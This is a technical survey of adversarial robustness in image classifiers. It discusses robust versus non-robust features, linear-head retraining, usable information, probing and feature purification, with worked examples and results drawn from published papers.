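An attacked example whose strong input is right looks just like a clean example of the other class whose strong input is wrong. The classifier finds the true class only where it would have misclassified that clean example, which happens with probability q. By the same reasoning, it finds the true class with probability r when the strong input is wrong. So

robust accuracy = p·q + (1 − p)·r,

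which is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. To be nearly perfect on clean data, a classifier has to side with the weak inputs in the 5% of cases where the strong input is wrong. The attacker makes the other 95% look like those cases.

A second theorem concerns the weights learned by a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the average of max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)) plus a penalty on the squared weights. If the mean of each of the d weak inputs is at least 4/√d, ordinary training produces a classifier with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produces one that scores 95% on both, because it uses only the strong input.

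The worst attack adds ε·(|w_1| + |w_2| + …) inside the maximum. Each unit of weight on a weak input lowers 1 − y·(w·x) by the input's mean, on average, but lets the attack raise it by at least twice as much. Putting weight on a weak input therefore increases the loss, so the loss is lowest when that weight is zero.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real images. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s using the 784 pixel values, with an l∞ limit of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their calculation suggests that a pixel helps under attack only if the average of y·x_i is at least ε in absolute value. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, the ordinary classifier scored 98.4% clean and 13.7% under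 attack, and the adversarially trained one scored 94.1% and 76.1%. (The published test figures for the second classifier must contain an error, since they put its accuracy under attack above its clean accuracy.)

When the weakly correlated pixels were removed by hand, leaving only a few of the most strongly correlated ones, ordinary training produced a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one. This is good evidence that robustness in this task depends on which pixels the classifier gives weight to. Some of the discarded pixels may not have been useful, though, since some weak correlations arise by chance in a limited training set.

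### From shifted features to wrong predictions

In the digit classifier, the pixels are the features, so the attack limit sets how far each feature can move. In a deep network, how far the features can move depends on the encoder. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems that connect the movement of the feature vector to the robustness of a linear head. The theorems hold regardless of how the head and encoder were trained, so they apply to both the original heads and heads retrained on clean data.

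The more useful of the two gives a condition for a single image. Suppose the network assigns image x to class y, and write W_k for row k of the head. No permitted δ changes the prediction if, for all of them,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ the minimum over j ≠ y of (W_y − W_j)·f(x) / ‖W_y − W_j‖,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The numerator on the right is the logit margin, the lead of class y over class j. Dividing it by ‖W_y − W_j‖ gives the distance in feature space from z to the boundary where class j overtakes class y. An image is therefore safe if the attacker cannot move its feature vector as far as the nearest boundary.

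The proof is short. After the attack, the margin over class j is

(W_y − W_j)·f(x) + (W_y − W_j)·(f(x + δ) − f(x)).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the second term is at least −‖W_y − W_j‖ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, so the condition ensures that it cannot outweigh the first term.

The left side of the condition depends on the encoder and the attack, but the right side also depends on the head, so two heads on the same encoder can differ in robustness. In the two-feature model, with w in place of W_y − W_j, take an image of class +1 with z = (1.5, −0.5), whose second feature is misleading. The attacker can move z by at most √(0.3² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.24. For the head w = (1, 0), the boundary is 1.5 away, so the prediction is safe. The head w = (1, 1) also classifies the clean image correctly, but its boundary is only 0.71 away, and the attack flips the prediction by changing the score from 1.0 to −0.5.

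The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it uses the length of the shift and ignores its direction. In one of their tests, Nern and colleagues found that only 13.4% of images met it, although 42.2% withstood the attack. The condition can even hold for the less robust head and fail for the more robust one. For an image with z = (1, 1), the boundary is 1.41 away for the clean head and 1 away for the robust head, so the condition guarantees only the clean head's prediction. The attack changes neither prediction, and it leaves the image farther from the robust head's boundary than from the clean head's.

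The attacker can push z towards the boundary of the head (1, 0) by 0.3, which reduces the distance from 1 to 0.7. For the clean head, (1, 1), the push is 1.5/√2 = 1.06, which reduces the distance from 1.41 to 0.35. The clean head loses more distance because its boundary lies in the direction in which the features move most easily. A clean-retrained head can thus have larger margins on clean images and still be less robust.

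Nern and colleagues' other theorem bounds the loss. For cross-entropy on a fixed set of images, it gives

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ 2 · (the largest ‖W_k‖) · (the average over images of the largest ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖).

The bound has a factor of 2 because changing every logit by at most t changes the cross-entropy by at most 2t. For new images from the same source, the bound needs an extra term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of images grows.

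This bound also depends on the length of the head's rows. When Nern and colleagues penalized the head's weights and left the encoder unchanged, the length of the longest row fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the gap between the losses fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The bound is loose, since without the penalty it is about 8.6 and the actual gap is 0.74. It is also a poor guide to accuracy, because dividing all the weights by ten divides the bound by ten without changing any predictions. Rescaling the head does not affect the condition for single images, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

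### Sensitivity without margin

In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) concluded more optimistically that every linear head on robust features must be robust. They based this on a lemma about Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of a random quantity changes as another quantity changes.

To apply this to a network, one treats the feature vector of a fixed image as slightly random, for instance because of small random changes to the network's weights. Let g be the gradient of log p(z|x) with respect to the image. The Fisher information F_(z|x) is the average of the matrix g·gᵀ over images and noise, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the sensitivity to every pixel value. For a head with fewer outputs than features, Lemma 5.1 states that

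tr F_(Wz|x) ≤ tr F_(z|x).

So the logits are never more sensitive to the image than the features are. The proof uses the data processing inequality, under which no operation on z can add information about x.

The lemma is sound, but robust accuracy depends on margin as well as sensitivity, and there is no margin in the lemma. The two-feature model makes this concrete. Suppose a full-sized change in one image direction shifts the first feature by 0.3, a full-sized change in another shifts the second by 1.2, and the features' noise supplies the required randomness. The trace for the features is 0.3² + 1.2² = 1.53, and for a head w it is

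(0.09·w_1² + 1.44·w_2²) / (w_1² + w_2²).

This is 0.09 for the head (1, 0), 0.77 for (1, 1) and 1.44 for (0, 1). All three satisfy the lemma, which gives them the same upper limit, but their robust accuracies are 75.8%, 63.8% and 42.1%.

A head with low sensitivity can also have low robust accuracy. Suppose the encoder had a third feature with the same noise, a mean of 0.2 and a maximum shift of 0.25. A head that used only this feature would have a trace of 0.06, lower than any of the others. Its clean accuracy would be 57.9%, but its robust accuracy would be only 48.0% because the maximum shift is larger than the mean. Kumano points out that the average margin under attack does not generally determine robust accuracy either.

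The claim also assumes that adversarial training makes the whole feature vector stable. Terzi and colleagues write the training objective as the clean loss plus a penalty on changes in the predicted class probabilities, which depend on z only through the original head. The lemma bounds the sensitivity of the logits by that of the features but gives no bound in the other direction, so stable logits do not imply stable features. If the original head gives a feature no weight, that feature can change a lot without increasing the training loss, and a new head may rely on it.

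Finally, Fisher information describes very small changes to the image, and Terzi and colleagues link it to attacks through an approximation for small δ. Retraining caused the largest losses at l2 radii of 2 and above, where that approximation is least reliable. Terzi and Susto, who both cowrote the paper, later worked with Carletti on those retraining experiments, whose results count against the claim.

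## How information can be in the features and not in the prediction

A network can misclassify an image even though its encoder has computed features that would give the right answer. In the two-feature model, the robust head gives the second feature a weight of zero, so what that feature reveals about the label never reaches the prediction. In general, information about the label can fail to reach the prediction in three ways:

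- *Absent*: the encoder has discarded the information, and no function of z could recover it.
- *Unreadable*: z contains the information, but in a form that no linear head can extract.
- *Unused*: some linear head could extract the information from z, but the trained head doesn't.

If the features lack the information, the classifier needs a new encoder. If the features contain it but a linear head can't extract it, the classifier needs a more complicated head. If a linear head could extract it but the current one doesn't use it, the head needs only new weights.

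### Usable information

The standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another is Shannon's mutual information,

I(z; y) = H(y) − H(y|z),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the features and H(y|z) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. It counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could work out, so it cannot separate unreadable information from information that a linear head extracts easily. It also obeys the data processing inequality: for any function t, I(t(z); y) ≤ I(z; y). By this measure, the features of an image can never be more informative about the label than the raw pixels, which makes it hard to say what an encoder is for.

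*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), a paper on language models, concludes that if the aim is to measure Shannon information, one should always use the most powerful probe available. Under that aim, it also becomes doubtful whether probing reveals anything about the representation. The paper therefore calls for a formal definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

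Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. They limit the observer to a family G of predictors. Each predictor g turns z into a probability for every label, and it can also make a prediction g[∅] without seeing z. Then

- H_G(y|z) = the lowest average of −log g[z](y) that any g in G can reach
- H_G(y|∅) = the lowest average of −log g[∅](y) that any g in G can reach
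- I_G(z → y) = H_G(y|∅) − H_G(y|z)

The last line is the usable information. H_G(y|z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that the family G can achieve. Xu and colleagues require that a predictor always be able to ignore z, which ensures that usable information is never negative. A linear head can ignore z by setting its weights to zero and keeping only the constant term. If G contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. Enlarging G never raises H_G(y|z).

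For a small example, let a and b be two independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let G be the family of linear heads.

| Features z | Label y | Shannon information | Usable by linear heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | a | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (a, b) | a·b | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (a, b, a·b) | a·b | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, the label is +1 when the two flips agree. Neither flip alone correlates with the label, and a linear head cannot achieve a lower loss than a fifty-fifty guess. With a constant term, it can classify three of the four combinations correctly, but it then gives the correct label for the fourth such a low probability that its average loss is higher than that of guessing. Higher accuracy therefore does not always mean more usable information. In the third row, the encoder adds the product of the two flips as a feature. This adds no Shannon information, but it raises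 the usable information from zero to one bit.

Computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for this kind of information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted and plain versions have the same Shannon information about the topic, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, but a reader with realistic computing power can use only the plain version.

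With H_lin for the lowest loss that linear heads can reach, the loss L(W) of a head W on clean images splits into three parts:

L(W) = H(y|z) + [H_lin(y|z) − H(y|z)] + [L(W) − H_lin(y|z)].

The first part comes from absent information and any ambiguity in the images. The first bracket comes from unreadable information and the second from unused information. None of the parts can be negative.

In the two-feature model, the best classifier is linear, so a linear head can use all the information the features carry about the label. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the best linear head obtains 0.72 bits from the two features. Training against an attack of size 1 gives the head a weight of 1.4 on the first feature and zero on the second. That head obtains 0.46 bits on clean images and leaves 0.26 unused. Raising the first weight to 2 would recover about 0.02 of the unused bits without changing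 any predicted class.

### What the retrained head shows

The original head and the clean-retrained head are both linear and take the same features as input. H(y|z) and H_lin(y|z) are therefore the same for both, and any difference in their loss comes from how much linearly readable information they leave unused. Carletti and colleagues' tables list accuracy instead of loss, but the same reasoning applies. The best linear head is at least as accurate as the retrained one, so the eight-point gain from retraining on CIFAR-10 at ε_tr = 2 is a lower limit on how much less accurate the original head is than the best one. Rescaling the original head's outputs can't explain the gain, because it doesn't change which classes are predicted.

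Terzi and colleagues describe the information as "inaccessible for the classifier", an idea that Carletti and colleagues adopted to explain their results. When retraining the linear head recovers some of the lost accuracy, the information behind that gain was inaccessible only to the original head's weights. The accuracy that stays lost could reflect information that is absent from the features or that a linear head can't read.

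The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the ten scores, and these differences depend on at most nine directions in the 512-dimensional feature space. Moving z along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 503, does not change the prediction. Every linear head has such unused directions, even the best possible one. Ignoring them lowers accuracy only if they contain information about the label that the used directions lack. A probe trained on the unused directions alone could score well just because the features there duplicate the ones in use.

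Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a conditional version of usable information that deals with duplicates. Applied to a head W, it is

I_lin(z → y | Wz) = H_lin(y|Wz) − H_lin(y|z).

This compares the best linear layer on the ten old scores with the best linear head on all 512 features. Carletti and colleagues did not train a layer on the old scores, so part of their gain could come from recombining those scores, for example by lowering the score of a class that the original head predicts too often. Training a layer on the ten scores would test this and take little compute.

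### Effective information and effective images

Terzi and colleagues meant something else by accessibility. They wanted to explain how one can reconstruct images from a robust network's features when the network itself classifies images relatively badly. Shannon information is no help, because for an exactly invertible encoder and continuous pixel values it is infinite, whatever the network does with the features. They turned to a measure that Alessandro Achille, one of the coauthors, had developed earlier with Stefano Soatto. It works by adding noise to the weights:

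1. Measure how strongly the predictions depend on each of the network's weights, using the Fisher information matrix F of the weights w.
2. Draw random noise n with covariance β·F⁻¹, where β sets the overall amount. Weights that matter little get a lot of noise. If F is diagonal and its entry for one weight is a hundred times larger than for another, the first weight's noise is a tenth as large.
3. Run the image through the encoder with the noisy weights to get z_n = f_(w+n)(x).
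4. The effective information is I(x; z_n), the information about the image that survives the noise.

The reasoning is that training on random batches of images also adds noise to the weights, so a network cannot learn to rely on information that this noise would destroy.

Effective information is about the image, while usable information is about the label. Effective information also depends on the original head, because the matrix F measures how the predicted probabilities respond to the weights, and those probabilities are computed through that head. Suppose some encoder weights serve only one feature, and the head gives that feature a weight of zero. Changing those encoder weights has no effect on the predictions, so they get very large noise and the feature contributes almost nothing to the effective information. The noise isn't added when the network runs, so a new head could still read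 the feature, which can have plenty of usable information about the label.

Terzi and colleagues also used the noise to make pictures. The effective image of x is the image x′ that minimises

‖f_(w+n)(x) − f_w(x′)‖,

so its features in the normal network match those of x in the noisy one. They present these images as what the classifier in effect sees, with the details of x that don't affect its predictions removed. In the images for CIFAR-10, they noticed that the colour green goes closely with the class frog, and they took this as a sign that robust features are not always good ones.

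Effective information depends on β, which the experimenter chooses, and a large enough β can make it arbitrarily small. Terzi and colleagues' argument that adversarial training reduces it relies on approximations, and the effective images are only visual illustrations. None of this measures how much information about the class the original head leaves unused.

### Reconstructing images from features

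The reconstructions that puzzled them came from Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. To reconstruct a target image x₂ from its features, they started from an unrelated image x₁, or from noise, and used gradient descent to find the change δ that minimises

‖f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₂)‖.

The search uses only the target's features, not its pixels. With an l2 adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result resembled the target in its main visible characteristics but was not an exact copy. The same was true for images of classes the network had not been trained on and for structured random patterns. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the search matched the features just as easily, but the result often still looked like the starting image.

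Engstrom and colleagues then limited the size of δ. For the ordinary network, a small change to the starting image was enough to nearly match the target's features. For the robust network, the search came close only when the limit was far larger than the training radius. Images with similar robust features therefore tend to look alike, which is not true of ordinary features.

This is good evidence that a robust encoder keeps much of what is visible in an image, but weaker evidence that an ordinary encoder discards more. The search found artificial images that the ordinary encoder confuses, but it may still give clearly different features to different photographs. Terzi and colleagues point out that researchers had already reconstructed images from ordinary features, though only by adding assumptions about what images look like or by training for reconstruction.

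Even an excellent reconstruction of the image from z would not show that a linear head can read the class. If z determined the image exactly, I(z; y) would equal I(x; y), but H_lin(y|z) could still be high. In the extreme case, z is the raw pixels, which reproduce the image perfectly, yet a linear classifier on pixels is poor at recognising cats. Almudévar and Ortega treat reconstruction of the input as the most demanding task, since two encoders that keep the same information about the image must also keep the same information about any label computed from it. This holds for Shannon information, but it doesn't follow that a linear head could use the information equally well from both encoders.

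The search also takes far more computation than the head. A head computes one weighted sum per class, while the search runs the encoder again at every step. In Terzi and colleagues' tests, it took about 8,000 steps to converge (about 200 if they perturbed the weights once at the start). A person then looks at the result and recognises a dog, so the person's visual system does the classifying.

The reconstructions are also inexact. A ResNet-50 turns the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture into 2,048 features, and any continuous function that does this must give some possible pictures the same features. Photographs are a tiny part of all possible pictures, so the encoder could in principle give every photograph different features. But a reconstruction may have the right shape and colour and the wrong markings, and if those markings distinguish two species of bird, the features lack the information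 needed for the label.

### Linear transfer to other tasks

Training linear heads on new labels tests more directly what they can extract from the features. Terzi and colleagues trained new heads for other data sets on ordinary and robust ResNet-50 encoders. They also retrained the batch normalisation layer just before the head, so the procedure was not quite a linear probe. The robust encoders had an l2 training radius of 1 for CIFAR and 3 for ImageNet. The table shows some of the results, as percent accuracy on clean test images.

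| Encoder's training data | New task | Robust encoder | Ordinary encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 58.34 | 36.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 76.89 | 67.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 44.92 | 35.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.61 | 55.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.47 | 80.18 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 76.90 | 50.46 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.78 | 84.72 |
| ImageNet | Bird species | 35.91 | 53.58 |
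| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 66.25 | 88.39 |

An encoder can learn to recognise the ten kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 without distinguishing a 3 from an 8. But a new head on the robust CIFAR-10 encoder identifies the digits in house numbers with 58% accuracy, compared with 37% for the ordinary encoder. Terzi and colleagues found that the advantage of robust encoders grows with the distance between the old task and the new one. The ordinary encoder does better on tasks close to the old one, such as classifying birds or dogs after training on ImageNet. ImageNet has many classes of both, and the dog data set consists of ImageNet pictures.

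The result for birds fits the suspicion about reconstructions. A robust encoder can keep enough of a picture for a person to recognise a bird without keeping linearly readable information about its species. The experiment doesn't show whether the features lack that information or hold it in a form that a linear head can't read.

In another test, however, they retrained the batch normalisation layers throughout the network, and transfer accuracy from CIFAR-100 to SVHN rose to 91.34% for the robust encoder and 91.12% for the ordinary one. Those layers only rescale and shift signals, yet adjusting them nearly closed a fifteen-point gap between the encoders. The ordinary encoder's filters could evidently respond to digits, even though its final features were poor for classifying them.

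The advantage of robust encoders also depends on the setup. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* reports that the ordinary encoder did better on two of the same dataset pairs, by 49.66% to 41.59% from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and by 90.49% to 88.33% from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Its robust encoders were trained against l∞ attacks, its CIFAR encoders had a different architecture, and only the last layer was retrained. Neither pair involves house numbers, where Terzi and colleagues found the largest gaps, so the two papers disagree more about moderately distant tasks than about very distant ones.

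### Heads with hidden layers

If a robust encoder's features contained a lot of information that a linear head couldn't extract, a more complicated head should be able to extract it. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* tests this on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-50 encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet at an l∞ limit of 5/255. A linear head with about 200,000 weights classified 88.84% of the clean training images correctly, so it could not fit them all. The experimenters then added hidden layers of 2,048 units each between the features and the output.

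One hidden layer was enough for 100% accuracy on the training images. Accuracy on the held-out validation images did not rise, and adding more layers lowered it slightly. Dropout and batch normalisation, which can reduce overfitting, helped a little.

The perfect training score is almost no evidence of how much information the features contain, because a large enough head can memorise the label of every training image as long as no two of them have the same features. The validation score is the relevant measure, and it shows no sign that the features contain much unreadable information.

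This conclusion may depend on the amount of data. With unlimited data, the best head with a hidden layer would be at least as good as the best linear one, since it belongs to a larger family. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and the linear head was already overfitting: its validation accuracy was 68.88%, twenty points below its training accuracy. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in estimating usable information shrinks as the sample grows, and their bound on this error is looser for more complex families. A bigger head may therefore need far more images before it shows any advantage. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes more generally that readability is a matter of degree, because the same information can require more or less data and a simpler or more complex decoder.

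The test also used an encoder trained on one data set and labels from another, so it can't show whether a hidden layer would help on CIFAR-10 with Carletti and colleagues' own encoders.

### The same pattern without attacks

Heads also leave useful features unused after ordinary training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that rely on a feature correlated with the label but irrelevant to it. In the artificial Waterbirds data set, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds appear against the matching background of water or land. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 98.1%, with each combination of bird type and background weighted by how common it is in training, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 74.9%.

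Kirichenko and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new linear head on a small set of Waterbirds images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%. For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where only 1% of the training images show blond men, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The encoder was already computing features of the birds and the hair before the head was retrained. On Waterbirds, this is partly due to earlier training on ImageNet, which would have produced bird features anyway.

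They also tested networks without such earlier training, on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 that matched the label in every training image, and the bottom half showed a harder image that also matched the label. The networks used only the top half and scored 0% on the worst group when the halves conflicted. When the bottom half showed other digits or clothes, a new head trained on the same features could recover its information with high accuracy, so the features contained information that the original prediction did not use. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks, a new head did not recover the information accurately, so it was either absent or unreadable. The original accuracy was 0% in all three cases, so only the retraining revealed this difference.

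The bird experiment closely parallels adversarial training. Each original head has weights that suit its own training images, and a different mixture of images requires different weights. The background helps classify 95% of the training birds, just as avoiding fragile features helps classify attacked images. In both experiments, the new head loses some of the old head's strengths. However, retraining reduces reliance on unreliable features in the bird experiment and increases it in the adversarial one.

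Later work has raised two doubts about last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appear next to nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but on benign lesions without a patch it fell from 94% to 78%. The new head gave 96% of the features a weight of zero. Le and colleagues found that some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A head can only reweight such a mixed feature or offset it with others, so retraining isn't guaranteed to remove the patch's influence. Their evidence for mixed features is heat maps for selected images, which they concede may be inaccurate.

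Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why last-layer retraining works. Some earlier papers had reported gains even when the new head was trained on data as unbalanced as the original training set, which suggested that retraining itself helped. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of the data in both stages of training, on two image and two text data sets. Retraining helped substantially only when the new data were better balanced than the old. When the balance was the same, retraining was not significantly better than training the whole network once on all the data.

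Their finding shows that the improvement came from the new data, not from refitting the head. It doesn't cast doubt on the unused features. Carletti and colleagues' experiment has no control for refitting alone. Refitting alone brought no improvement on four other data sets, which makes it somewhat more likely that the clean images account for most of the gain in their experiment too, although adversarial training may leave a head less well fitted than ordinary training does.

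### What a probe can show about use

An accurate probe shows that information can be decoded from a network's features, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021) reviewed this and other limits of probing in *Probing Classifiers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a layer may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the features of a single patch containing an object, but replacing those features with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same patches, yet replacing the features changed the answer. The experiment used one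 small model and artificial images of black squares and rectangles, so it shows that readability and use can each occur without the other, but not how often this happens.

Testing whether a model uses a property therefore requires intervening on its features. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that removes a property from a language model's features and measures how the model's predictions change. A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), describes the test as four checks: the features contain the property, removing it makes predictions worse, removing an equal amount of random information does less damage, and putting the property back restores performance. The comparison with random removal matters because almost any damage to the features can make predictions worse.

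*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features that a probe for truth relied on with those that affected a language model's true-or-false answers. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that both the probe and the model relied on changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%.

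The last layer of an image classifier is an easier case because only the head takes z as input. Replacing a coordinate z_j with its average changes the score for class k by exactly W_kj times the change in z_j, so one can calculate how much the original head relies on each coordinate. The calculation has to include how much the feature varies as well as its weight, since a small weight on a feature that varies a lot can matter more than a large weight on one that hardly varies.

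It is harder to tell which features account for a new head's gain in accuracy. Suppose two coordinates of z are exact copies of each other. Changing a head's weights on them from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 leaves its predictions the same, because both coordinates carry the same information. But someone comparing the weights would conclude that the new head had found a feature the old one ignored. Real features are rarely exact copies, but many are strongly correlated, so the weights that change most in retraining don't reliably identify neglected features. A better test is to remove a direction from z, refit the new head without it, and check how much of the gain disappears.

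## Why the encoder keeps features its head ignores

During adversarial training, the encoder learns about the labels only through the head. For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector is

∇_z L = Wᵀ(p − e_y),

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If a feature's weight is zero for every class, its entry in this gradient is zero, so training gives the encoder no reason to build that feature. Yet Carletti and colleagues found predictive features that the original head leaves largely unused.

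A zero gradient does not remove the feature either. Weight decay is the main thing that could, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With Carletti and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, an encoder weight that received no other updates would keep about a third of its size over 150 epochs of plain gradient descent. With momentum, which many training recipes add, it would shrink to almost nothing, but they don't mention whether they used it. Most encoder weights serve several features, though, and a weight that also helps a feature in use keeps receiving gradient updates. A full explanation therefore has to cover both how the unused features arise and why they last.

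### Non-robust features that predict the label

The unused features raise accuracy on clean images and lower it under attack, so they are probably useful, non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. To show that photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else predicts the label:

1. Take a training image and pick a new class for it.
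2. Attack an ordinarily trained network with a small perturbation until it assigns the image to the new class.
3. Store the attacked image with the new class as its label.
4. Train a second network on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

To a person, the training set looks mislabelled, because a picture that still looks like a ship has the label "frog". The new class was chosen at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, which gave all the ships the same wrong label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeats both versions. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing scores 10%.

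| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Attacked images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% |

With random labels, some of the accuracy may come from slight changes that the attack makes to robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a later analysis that found this contribution small. The fixed rule gives stronger evidence despite the lower score, because the visible features then predict the wrong class, and a network that relied on them would do worse than chance on the test images.

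Other adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network and carry hardly any information about the labels. Crawford and colleagues also made attacks of this kind, which fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on those images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing.

The finding also holds for medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version on five data sets with an l∞ limit of 4/255. The second network did better than chance on all five, scoring 59.24% on microscope images of tissue (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Adversarial training, which discourages the use of these features, lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%. When the test images were blurred or otherwise altered, however, the adversarially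 trained network scored 45.78%, against 24.89% for the standard one. Non-robust features can therefore raise accuracy on images from the same source as the training set but lower it elsewhere.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these features work only for supervised learning, in which a network trains on labels. They made one set of CIFAR-10 images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. They trained encoders on each set in four ways, three of which use no labels, and measured each encoder with a linear probe. At worst, encoders trained on the robust set reached 0.791 of the accuracy that the same method reaches with natural images, while those trained on the non-robust set reached 0.307. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one way of learning than real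 properties of the objects.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word "useful", but it doesn't undermine the explanation of the retraining effect. The head retrained on clean data does supervised classification with the original labels, and Li and colleagues agree that non-robust features help with that task.

A more important gap is that these experiments used small perturbations and extracted their features from ordinary networks. Carletti and colleagues found the largest effects in encoders trained at l2 radii of 2 to 4, where an attacker can change every pixel value by nine to eighteen brightness steps. A feature that fails under such an attack may be a texture or marking that a person can easily see.

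### Leftovers from early training

Carletti and colleagues suggest that the unused features are left over from the start of training. An attacker has little to exploit in an untrained network, so the first attacks may be uninformative. The network could then learn features poorly suited to robust classification and never fully lose them.

Li and Li (2024) proved something similar for a simple network in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. Their artificial images consist of patches. Each class has a robust feature that appears strongly in a few patches and a non-robust feature that appears weakly in many. In their simulation, the robust feature has strength 2 in one patch and the non-robust feature has strength 1 in fifteen. The attacker can change a patch by 1.2, which is enough to erase the non-robust feature but not the robust one.

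Let A and B measure how strongly a unit of the network has learned the robust and the non-robust feature. Early in training, each step increases them roughly in proportion to

- A: A² · (1 · 2³) · (1 − a)³
- B: B² · (15 · 1³) · (1 − b)³

where a and b are the shares of each feature that the attack removes. At first the network's weights are small, so its gradients and the resulting attacks are small too, and a and b are near zero. The non-robust feature then has the larger factor, 15 against 8, and grows faster. As B grows, the attack on it strengthens until b reaches 1 and growth stops. The attack can remove at most 60% of the robust feature, so A keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, the network first reached perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy, and robustness began to rise only after about 150 rounds of training.

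The non-robust feature stops growing in these equations, but nothing makes it shrink, which is what the leftover explanation requires. However, Li and Li's network adds up its units with fixed weights, so it has no trainable head that could learn to ignore a feature. Its early attacks are also weak because Li and Li scale the attack step by the size of the gradient. This may not apply to Carletti and colleagues' networks, since they use steps of fixed length. Even their first attacks were therefore full-sized, though they could still have pointed in unhelpful directions.

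Ordinary training before adversarial training is the extreme case of a weak early attack. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) compared adversarial training from random weights with adversarial training that started from an ordinarily trained ResNet-34. Across four kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy differed by at most half a point, and the ordinary start gave 0.9 to 2.1 points more clean accuracy. A long period without attacks therefore hardly changed the finished network's accuracy with its original head. It may still have changed the features in the encoder, which training linear heads on clean images for both frozen encoders would test.

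The reverse experiment, using informative attacks from the first epoch, could refute the explanation. One could, for example, compute these attacks on another network that had already finished adversarial training. If the new head still gained as much clean accuracy as before, weak early attacks could not be the cause.

### Incomplete purification

Allen-Zhu and Li's main claim is that adversarial training mostly cleans up features that ordinary training would also learn. In their model, an image is a sum of a few patterns, about k out of d possible ones, plus noise. After ordinary training, the weights of a typical unit are approximately

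one pattern + (k/d) · (a signed sum of all the other patterns),

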